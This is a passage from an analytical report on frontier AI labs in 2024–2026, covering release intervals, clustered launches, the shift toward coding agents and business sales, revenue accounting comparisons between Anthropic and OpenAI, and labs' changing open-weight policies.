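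| Median days between releases | 2024, strict | 2025, strict | 2026, strict | 2024, looser | 2025, looser | 2026, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84 | 126 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 37 | 32.5 |
| Anthropic | 124 | 75 | 56 | 101.5 | 65 | 24 |
| Google | 133 | 67.5 | 134 | 74 | 19 | 38.5 |
| Meta | 185.5 | 256 | 92 | 84.5 | 120 | 92 |
| DeepSeek | 210 | 93.5 | 98 | 187 | 63 | 98 |
| Mistral | 87.5 | 170 | 356 | 77 | 51 | 322 |
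| xAI | – | 104.5 | 141 | – | 91 | 70.5 |

In 2023 the strict median gap between releases was 74 days for Anthropic, 75 for Mistral, 144 for Meta and 210 for Google. The other three labs had no completed gap that year, so there is too little data for a comparison.

The spread is the standard deviation of the labs' medians. For *n* labs with medians *m*₁ to *m*ₙ and an average of *m̄*, it is

*s* = √[ ((*m*₁ − *m̄*)² + … + (*m*ₙ − *m̄*)²) / *n* ].

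The calculation leaves out xAI because the group has to stay the same from year to year and xAI's first model in Epoch's list dates from December 2024.

| Spread between labs, in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six labs, strict | 47 | 66 | 104 |
| Six labs, looser | 43 | 31 | 103 |
| Five labs (without Mistral), strict | 45 | 69 | 30 |
| Five labs (without Mistral), looser | 47 | 34 | 31 |

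Across all six labs, the spread more than doubled between 2024 and 2026 under either definition. The increase is entirely due to one gap of nearly a year between Mistral releases. Without Mistral, the spread fell by about a third. Epoch lists only models it has scored, so a missing Mistral release could account for part of that gap.

Even the remaining five labs mostly sped up rather than converged. On the strict definition, their average gap between releases fell by 41 per cent, from 147 days to 87, while the spread between labs fell by 33 per cent. On the looser definition, the falls were 43 and 33 per cent. Relative to the average gap, the labs therefore differed slightly more in 2026 than in 2024.

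One missing date could change the result under the strict definition. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* mention a Gemini 3.5 Pro that is absent from Epoch's list. If Google released it as a flagship between February and August 2026, Google's median could drop from 134 days to about 90. The spread among the five labs would be about 19 days, and they would have converged by any measure. Under the looser definition, an extra Google release would not bring the labs closer together, because Google is already one of the faster ones.

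The 2026 figures also somewhat overstate how quickly the labs release models. They include short gaps between releases that ended by August but omit long gaps still under way, such as any at Mistral after April.

This uncertainty does not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 their medians differed by 3.5 days on the strict definition and 8.5 on the looser one, compared with 40 and 50 days in 2024. Since August, OpenAI has followed GPT-5.6 Sol with two more flagships, GPT-6 Astra (3 September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November), and Anthropic has followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Fable 5.2 (9 November). Including these releases, the medians for the year are 56 days for OpenAI and 69.5 for Anthropic.

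*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases from seven labs up to July 2026, with Moonshot in place of Mistral. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 and then 29, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35. By this broader count, the two labs were already releasing models at similar rates in 2024, and both then sped up. Across the industry, the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026, but Segreto attributes much of that change to the growing number of labs. Google's gap widened in 2026.

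*Plotting AI model release cadence* likewise found that OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating by June 2026 while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. Meta and DeepSeek look faster in the figures above because each released two more flagships in July and August, and two or three releases are enough to change a lab's apparent pace.

### Launches in the same week

Every one of the seven labs except Google released a large model between April 8 and April 28, 2026. Meta released Muse Spark on the 8th, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, and xAI released a test version of Grok 4.3 on the 17th. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the 23rd, DeepSeek released V4 Pro on the 24th, and Mistral released Medium 3.5 on the 28th.

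A run like this can happen without the labs coordinating or reacting to each other. If the industry averages one release every eight days, as Segreto calculated, some weeks will contain three by chance.

Launches by the same two labs on the same day are harder to put down to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have had at least four:

- 14 March 2023: GPT-4 and the first Claude
- 5 August 2025: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and Claude Opus 4.1
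- 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6
- 22 September 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5

Over that period OpenAI released general language models on about 30 dates and Anthropic on 26. If each lab had picked its weekdays at random, they would have released on the same day about once. Both tend to avoid Fridays, which raises the expected number a little, but four shared dates is still more than chance would usually produce. Their flagship releases were also close together in 2026. Four of each lab's six came within eight days of one of the other's, compared with about two expected from random timing.

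Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched models four times in ten days in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on the 9th, and Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available the next day. Google had already announced Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026), twelve days before Anthropic's launch, so at most it chose the date of release in response. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.

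### Rivals' launches and shared methods

News of a rival can change the launch date of a nearly finished model, as happened with ChatGPT in 2022. Technical progress, by contrast, should affect how many models a lab can release in a year.

The end of 2025 fits this division. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 prompted a series of announcements, first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 came six days after Gemini 3, so it must have been almost ready by then. GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 and only 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.1 had scored about three points below Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 scored slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI had a clear reason to hurry, and the unusually short interval suggests that it did, though it may already have planned a December release.

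Leads are now short enough to make such timing worthwhile. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, but that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. That is close to the interval between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The two figures are related, however, because labs that release more often will overtake one another more often, whatever their motives.

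Much of the competition between flagship models is over price. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI marketed GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly equal to Astra at a fifth of the price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that a more intelligent model was no longer enough for a successful launch, and that labs also had to address customers' concerns. Labs that sell to the same customers have a commercial reason to respond quickly to a price cut.

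Chip deliveries are a less likely cause of the labs' shared release rhythm. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. A site that large may determine when a lab can attempt a much larger model. But data centres do not open every few weeks, so new ones cannot explain why GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. They also would not explain why DeepSeek launched V4 Pro the day after GPT-5.5, since US export controls keep it from buying the best American chips.

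Shared methods explain more. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek had a preview of one by 20 November, according to the newsletter *From Code Red to Code Red*. Google released a first, experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards. When scores rise that quickly, labs more often have a model worth releasing.

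Every lab could use the new method, but only some of them sped up steadily. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suggested that if AI systems have begun to help build their successors, even in a limited way, the labs that use them best should release more often. He saw this pattern only at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence* set out to test his explanation. Release dates alone cannot confirm the cause, since those two labs also depend more directly on selling models than Google or Meta do. If Mollick is right, the same technology could widen the gap in release frequency between the leaders and the other labs.

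### What the dates leave out

Labs develop several models at once, so the time between launches is not the time available for testing. Shorter intervals raise the concern that labs spend less time testing each model before release, but do not show that they do. Anthropic released Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8, yet selected organisations had been using a preview of a model in the same class for 63 days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described "multiple weeks" of searching for weaknesses and strengthening safeguards before a limited preview on 26 June. General release followed 13 days later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Neither case shows a trend in testing time, which would require comparable figures for earlier models.

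A release date does not guarantee that people can use the model, either. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch under a US export-control directive and began restoring it on 1 July, so the company's newest flagship was unavailable for most of its first three weeks. Selected users also had the preview that preceded Fable 5 before Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out. For two months, Anthropic had a better model than any it sold to the public, and its public release dates reflected its decisions about access as much as the pace of its research.

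## Coding agents and sales to businesses

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose release schedules became very similar in 2026, also both prioritized coding agents that year. These agents use tools to carry out software tasks over many steps, whereas earlier assistants only suggested lines of code. Anthropic already earned most of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI still earned most of its revenue from individual ChatGPT subscribers.

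### What a coding agent does

A programmer gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent reads the relevant files, plans the change, edits the code and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the code and tries again. Once the tests pass, it can commit the change to the project. This can take hours, and at every step the model has to process the instructions, the files and the results so far.

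Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025 and launched it fully in mid-2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) within six months of the launch, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. In the prospectus for its share offering, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic had an incentive to make this claim because it was selling shares, but its rivals almost certainly noticed sales on this scale.

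OpenAI's equivalent is Codex. By February 2026 OpenAI had named a flagship model, GPT-5.3-Codex, after it. Google offers Gemini CLI, which runs in a programmer's command line, and Antigravity, a code editor built around agents. Mistral and xAI have coding agents too.

Many labs may have arrived at similar coding agents through shared technology, without copying one another. An agent depends on a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes. Reasoning models, which several labs introduced within months of one another, do this much better than their predecessors. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in the same month as its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Labs had also trained models for programming well before then, such as DeepSeek's Coder in November 2023. Shared technology doesn't explain, however, why OpenAI dropped other products to concentrate on a coding agent.

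### Why metered use earns more

Most consumers pay a lab a fixed monthly price, while businesses often pay by the amount of text their software sends to and receives from a model. The difference matters much more for an agent that works for hours than for a chatbot that answers a few questions a day.

If a customer uses *q* units of computing in a month and each unit costs the lab *c*, a subscription at a flat price *F* earns the lab *F* − *cq*. The lab loses money once *q* is greater than *F*/*c*, which is why chatbot subscriptions come with usage limits. With metered billing at a price *p* per unit, the lab earns (*p* − *c*)*q*, which grows with use as long as the price is above the cost. Because a coding agent raises *q* enormously, a lab that charges by volume earns the most from its heaviest users, who would be the least profitable customers for a lab that sells only subscriptions.

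Anthropic's large business customers spend far more on heavy users of its coding agent, Claude Code, than on employees who don't use it. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (GeekPark, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's prospectus and its financial notes, gives figures for Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month. Claude Max, by comparison, cost at most $200 a month.

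Anthropic earned $3.8 billion from metered use in 2025 and $0.8 billion from subscriptions, a split of 83 to 17 per cent. In the first half of 2026 the split was about 80 to 20. Subscriptions include seats that businesses buy for their staff, so individuals contributed less than a fifth of revenue.

Businesses can also raise their spending without signing up again. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning a group of customers from a year earlier was now spending about nine times as much. The company left individual subscribers out of this calculation because they pay a fixed price, so their spending cannot grow in this way. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026.

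GeekPark read Anthropic's prospectus as evidence that the company does not much care about ordinary users. The prospectus gives no count of daily users or paying subscribers, and it classifies the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing expense. The accounting treatment is stronger evidence than the missing figures, since any company shows investors its best numbers. It suggests that Anthropic offers free access largely to win developers who will later persuade their employers to buy. Anthropic and OpenAI thus offer similar consumer products for partly different purposes.

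### OpenAI's return to business customers

On 16 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders were finalising a shift in strategy towards coding and business users. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff at a company-wide meeting that they could not miss the moment "because we are distracted by side quests". She also said Anthropic's recent gains should serve as a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*.

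The Journal's account rested on remarks to employees, and OpenAI declined to comment. But the company soon publicly acted on those remarks. On 24 March it announced that it would shut down Sora, the video app that had gone viral after its launch the previous September. It also stopped handling purchases inside ChatGPT and turned to helping people browse for products, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026) described Codex as the centre of a major shift within the company.

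Anthropic's success had put OpenAI under some pressure. The Peak's *OpenAI shuts down side quests* reported that many people thought OpenAI had fallen behind in the business market, particularly after an update in late 2025 made Claude Code better at programming. Simo's "wake-up call" remark is unusually direct evidence of a lab reacting to a rival. She may have exaggerated the threat to persuade staff to give up popular projects, but the sales figures support her claim.

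Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) called the plan a notable change for a company that had made ChatGPT a household name. As the headline indicates, the plan was also partly a return to the developers and businesses that OpenAI had seen as its main customers before ChatGPT. OpenAI may have learned more from Anthropic about how much businesses would pay than about what it could sell them.

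On 14 August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told shareholders that enterprise revenue now exceeded consumer revenue. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported that this had happened months earlier than the company forecast, and that consumers had accounted for 60 per cent of revenue at the start of the year. Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a conference in November that business customers brought in the bulk of its revenue. His statement may overstate the change, since 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, puts enterprise and consumer revenue at about half each.

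According to the same summary, OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled between the second and third quarters. If it made up half of the third quarter's $10 billion, it was about $2.5 billion in the second quarter, or 37 per cent of that quarter's $6.7 billion total. That is no higher than the share Friar gave for January. The March refocus therefore had little visible effect on the mix of customers until the summer, when OpenAI also released stronger models and cut its prices, so telling staff to concentrate on businesses was evidently not enough to win those customers.

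OpenAI's share of revenue from businesses rose by about ten percentage points in 2026. Anthropic's share was above 80 per cent throughout, if metered use is a fair guide. By this measure, the gap between the two narrowed from more than 40 points to about 30, almost entirely because OpenAI's share rose. OpenAI still had a larger consumer business than Anthropic had ever had.

### Comparing the two companies' revenue

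The revenue totals in Anthropic's prospectus show how quickly the company became a concern for OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) lists those totals, and GeekPark gives the share that came through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through cloud partners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% |
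| 2024 | $386 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% |

Forlini also reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 132 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and by 144 per cent in the second. Applied to the half-year total, those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion for the two quarters, and about $2.0 billion for the last quarter of 2025. This leaves roughly $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI took in about $3.8 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's revenue had more than doubled in a year, but had gone from nearly three times Anthropic's to about three fifths of it.

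However, the two companies count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship (cited in Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

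The difference matters because almost half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud partners. In October, 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* relayed a Bloomberg report that investors had tried to compare the two companies on the same basis and concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately. Anthropic's prospectus, published two weeks later, still doesn't allow an exact conversion, but it limits how large the distortion could be.

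Anthropic includes its partners' cut in sales and marketing expenses, along with advertising, staff costs and computing for free users. These expenses came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 23 per cent of revenue, so the partners' cut must have been smaller. If it also stayed below 23 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue on OpenAI's method was at least $13 billion. OpenAI's investors had seen an annualized figure of nearly $70 billion on Anthropic's method, against $50 billion on OpenAI's own. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion gives about $14 billion on Anthropic's method.

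| Third quarter of 2026 | As each company counts | Both counted gross | Both counted net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $17 billion | At least $13 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | About $14 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic was ahead on either basis, but by as little as $3 billion instead of $7 billion.

Annualized revenue is also confusing because OpenAI and Anthropic calculate it differently. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's figure was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, she explained that this number was an attempt to match Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界. In October, OpenAI expected to reach about $70 billion by the end of the year.

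Even with consistent accounting, annualized revenue can be far above what a fast-growing company takes in over a year. Anthropic quoted an annualized figure above $9 billion for 2025, a year in which it booked $4.6 billion. The figure fairly described the company's size at the end of the year, although Bloomberg's report treated such gaps as a serious flaw in the measure. Anthropic took in about $2.0 billion in the last quarter, which comes to $8 billion a year, and December was presumably the best month of the three.

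Market share estimates need similar care. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, nearly double its rival's share. The estimate comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and Pejic does not mention that the firm is an investor in Anthropic. As Pejic acknowledges, the estimate also leaves out much of what Google sells, because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud services.

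Menlo has an interest in the result, but other figures also put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's business revenue in the third quarter was about $5 billion. If metered use still made up 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, it came to about $13.6 billion before the cloud partners took their share. These amounts cannot confirm Menlo's figure of 55 per cent, however.

### Protocols, prices and partners

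The labs also copied or matched one another in how they connect, price and distribute their agents. An agent is more useful if it can reach a company's databases, documents and other software. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025.

A shared protocol reduces the number of connectors programmers have to write. If *m* applications each need a separate connector to each of *n* tools, the total is *m* × *n*. If they all use one protocol, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of *m* + *n*. With 7 applications and 100 tools, that means 107 connectors instead of 700. Once toolmakers had begun to support Anthropic's protocol, a rival with its own protocol would have had to persuade them to support a second one.

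Institutional isomorphism adds little to the explanation here, since the protocol is efficient because the labs share it. OpenAI and Google could work out this advantage without waiting for evidence that the protocol made money, and adopting it did not commit them to Anthropic's models or customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also competed on price. The Straits Times attributed OpenAI's recovery in 2026 to competitive new models, "aggressive price cuts" and more attention to agents. Forlini cites a report in The Information that software engineers were increasingly choosing OpenAI's models after the cuts had made them among the cheapest available. Anthropic responded with promotional discounts and cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and it cited that model's lower cost per task in its prospectus. A task can cost less because the model's price is lower or because the model needs fewer steps,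 and businesses that pay by volume benefit either way.

Such price competition should reduce profits, but Anthropic's accounts do not show its effect separately. The research firm Sacra calculates that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on computing fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The spending also includes computing for purposes other than serving customers, so the ratio does not show what the company earns on each sale.

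The two companies' applications are also becoming more alike. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files, operate other programs and carry out multi-step tasks without showing the user any code. According to the prospectus, people adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application. OpenAI had been planning a "super app" built on Codex since at least April, so this time OpenAI's plan was public first. Anthropic had time to copy it, but a company that already sells a chatbot and an agent has its own obvious reason to combine them.

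In March 2026 OpenAI was also in talks with some of the world's largest private equity firms about a joint venture to distribute its tools to the companies they own. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) put the venture's reported value at $10 billion before new investment. A private equity firm controls dozens of companies, so a single agreement can introduce a lab's models to all of them. Axios described such deals as common among frontier labs, which hope the companies will come to depend on their models and later become large customers.

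Anthropic has found many of its business customers through cloud companies. The share of its sales made through them rose from 11 to 48 per cent in under three years. Since cloud companies sell mainly to other businesses, this dependence probably reinforced Anthropic's existing focus on organisations. It does not explain OpenAI's change of direction, which Simo attributed to a rival's success.

### Sales before profits

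When Simo announced OpenAI's refocus to staff, Claude Code's sales were already public knowledge, but Anthropic had not yet made an operating profit. Its first, of $974 million, came in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, when Pejic notes that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, which implies that Anthropic lost about $450 million.

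Even specialists found Anthropic's profits hard to predict. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credited Claude Code with making the company the clear winner in selling AI at a profit. Their title forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, though that figure may leave out some costs.

OpenAI therefore copied a business that was selling well but had not been shown to be profitable. It still had much better evidence than when it released ChatGPT. By early 2026 OpenAI could see billions of dollars in sales and customers choosing its rival, Anthropic. Both are signs to expect if OpenAI was responding to competition. Mimicry fits less well, because OpenAI was much better known than Anthropic.

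The analyst Evans (2026) was less sure that OpenAI knew what it was doing. He saw its earlier projects, including a browser, a social video app and a device, as attempts to find something more durable than a model that any competitor could match. He argued that dropping them for coding and business software left open what the right product was and what advantage OpenAI would have. If he is right, OpenAI knew that businesses would pay for coding agents but not whether it could win those customers from Anthropic at a profit. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter, which resolved part of this doubt. Its operating loss also grew by $800 million that quarter, although revenue grew faster.

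Investors also disagree about whether OpenAI should become more like Anthropic. Pejic argues that OpenAI made a key mistake by putting consumers ahead of businesses. The investors Forlini interviewed thought OpenAI's consumer business could be a hidden strength, and one of them expected its well-known brand to bring higher margins. Coding agents had found buyers, but this did not show that a lab does better without a large consumer business, and OpenAI kept its own.

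The labs had less evidence of demand for the private equity ventures than for coding agents. In the spring of 2026, nobody could know whether companies introduced to a model by their owners would become large customers, so mimicry is a more plausible explanation for these deals than for the coding agents. But a lab can also reasonably bet on a new sales channel when one agreement reaches dozens of companies.

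## Open research and open weights

Metered sales depend on customers having to buy access to a model from the lab, or from a partner that shares the proceeds. A lab that publishes its weights gives up much of its control over access, because any company with enough chips can then run the model and sell access itself. As the labs came to rely more on metered sales, they stood to lose more revenue by publishing their weights.

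### Papers, weights and disclosure

People use "open" for several practices that labs adopt separately. Papers let other researchers learn from a lab's ideas and experiments. Open weights let anyone run and modify a finished model, even without knowing how the lab made it. Disclosure means explaining how a lab made a particular model, including its training data, computing power, tests and safeguards.

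OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. In 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a technical paper. A lab can therefore become more open in one respect and less open in another.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the full weights until November because it feared misuse. It never released the weights of GPT-3. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, gave test results but omitted the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety as reasons for the omissions.

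OpenAI told customers what GPT-4 could do and how they might use it, but withheld information a rival would need to build a similar model. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave GPT-4 all the available points for capabilities and 80 per cent for usage policy, but only 20 per cent for data and 14 per cent for computing power.

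OpenAI's early promises included an exception for safety but not for commercial advantage, so withholding details because of competition clearly departed from them. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety and competition each mattered.

OpenAI later made a partial return to open releases. On 5 August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was closed and more capable. OpenAI was probably responding to DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model released that January. Eleven days after R1's release, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. R1 had shown that an open model could win enormous attention, though not that it could make money for its developer. The gpt-oss release therefore looks more like mimicry than OpenAI's price cuts do, but OpenAI also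 had an ordinary competitive reason for it, which was to keep developers from building on a rival's model.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta began with the most open policy of the large American labs. It released Llama in February 2023 and published the weights of its successors for the next two years. In a 2024 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would spread AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to them.

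In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta's next flagship model, Muse Spark, was closed. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* described the change as a pivot away from open weights. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reported that Meta planned to offer the model to selected partners and might open later versions.

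| 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Private preview for selected partners |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Meta would not say whether it would open the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Access through Meta's own service for developers |
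| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |

The August release, Muse Glimmer, was small, with 30 billion parameters. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its licence as an improvement on those of the Llama models. However, Raschka reported in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that it scored slightly below Qwen3.6 27B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, on one independent index.

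Meta's more important announcement that day was its plan to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Axios expected the release within weeks (*Zuckerberg*, 2026), but it took more than two months. By then, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's flagship, because Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and the stronger Muse Wonder, introduced in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, found Meta unwilling to discuss the future of Muse Spark 1.3.

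Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on two linked desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In Meta's own tests, it scored about twice as high as the next-best American open model on one set of agent tasks, but several Chinese open models beat it at coding, as Riley (2026) noted in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

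Meta most likely kept its flagship models closed because its business had changed. In 2024 it could treat models as a cost of running its social networks. By 2026 it was selling access to them, and investors wanted evidence that its spending on AI would pay off. New leadership may also have contributed, since the closed models came from a laboratory that Meta had set up the year before and staffed at great expense. Meta is less likely to have been copying OpenAI, because OpenAI's models had been closed for years while Meta kept publishing its own.

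### Closed flagships and weaker open models

By late 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta all sold their best models and published the weights of weaker ones, such as Google's Gemma family. These open models are not always small, as Muse Spark Open shows. xAI has similarly published the weights of old models, releasing those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after Grok 4 had replaced it.

OpenAI and Meta reached this arrangement from opposite directions. OpenAI released some language model weights after more than five years of publishing none, while Meta stopped releasing the weights of its flagship models. The two labs now differ less than they did in 2024, so they have converged in the strict sense rather than merely both becoming more secretive.

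Other labs fit the pattern of convergence less well. Anthropic sells Claude without publishing weights for any version, while DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models, including V3 and R1. Because neither has changed its approach, the range of practice across labs is as wide as before.

Alibaba and Mistral are partly open. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025, only as a service. Mistral kept its Medium 3 model closed in 2025, then announced Large 4 in October 2026 as a challenger to the Chinese open models. Large 4's weights were still unavailable on 17 October, when Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta had released a stronger model, while Mistral and the American start-up Reflection had only announced scores for theirs.

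### Why labs close their best models

Open weights cut into the profits from metered sales. A lab that sells *q* units of computing at a price of *p* and a cost of *c* per unit earns (*p* − *c*)*q*, and has to recover its training cost *T* from that amount. Another company that hosts the same weights never paid *T*. If it can run the model at a cost of *h* per unit, it can profitably charge anything above *h*, so the lab cannot keep *p* much higher than *h* for long. When *h* is close to *c*, the lab earns almost nothing towards *T*, however popular its model becomes.

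Seven other platforms offered access to Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Meta's licence requires larger hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with Meta. Riley gives the threshold as $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months, while Lambert gives it as $20 million a month across the company's entire business. Lambert adds that other open developers use similar clauses to get a share of hosts' earnings. The new clause is aimed at companies that resell the model. The Llama 2 licence instead required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which affected only a handful of giant rivals.

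Labs also fear that rivals will learn from their work. Zuckerberg raised this concern even in *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's 10 August essay in favour of openness. He wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, but that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because customers want the most advanced model. His reasoning supports publishing a model about two months after its launch, which is close to what Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2.

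Distillation makes copying cheaper, and closing the weights does not prevent it, since a rival can train on the answers it receives as a paying customer. The lab can limit or block a customer's account, but it cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg instead defended the principle that a developer can learn from anything it can observe. But Meta restricts the use of its own model for distillation. The terms of Muse Spark Open also apply to the model's outputs, and Lambert found it legally unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs as training data.

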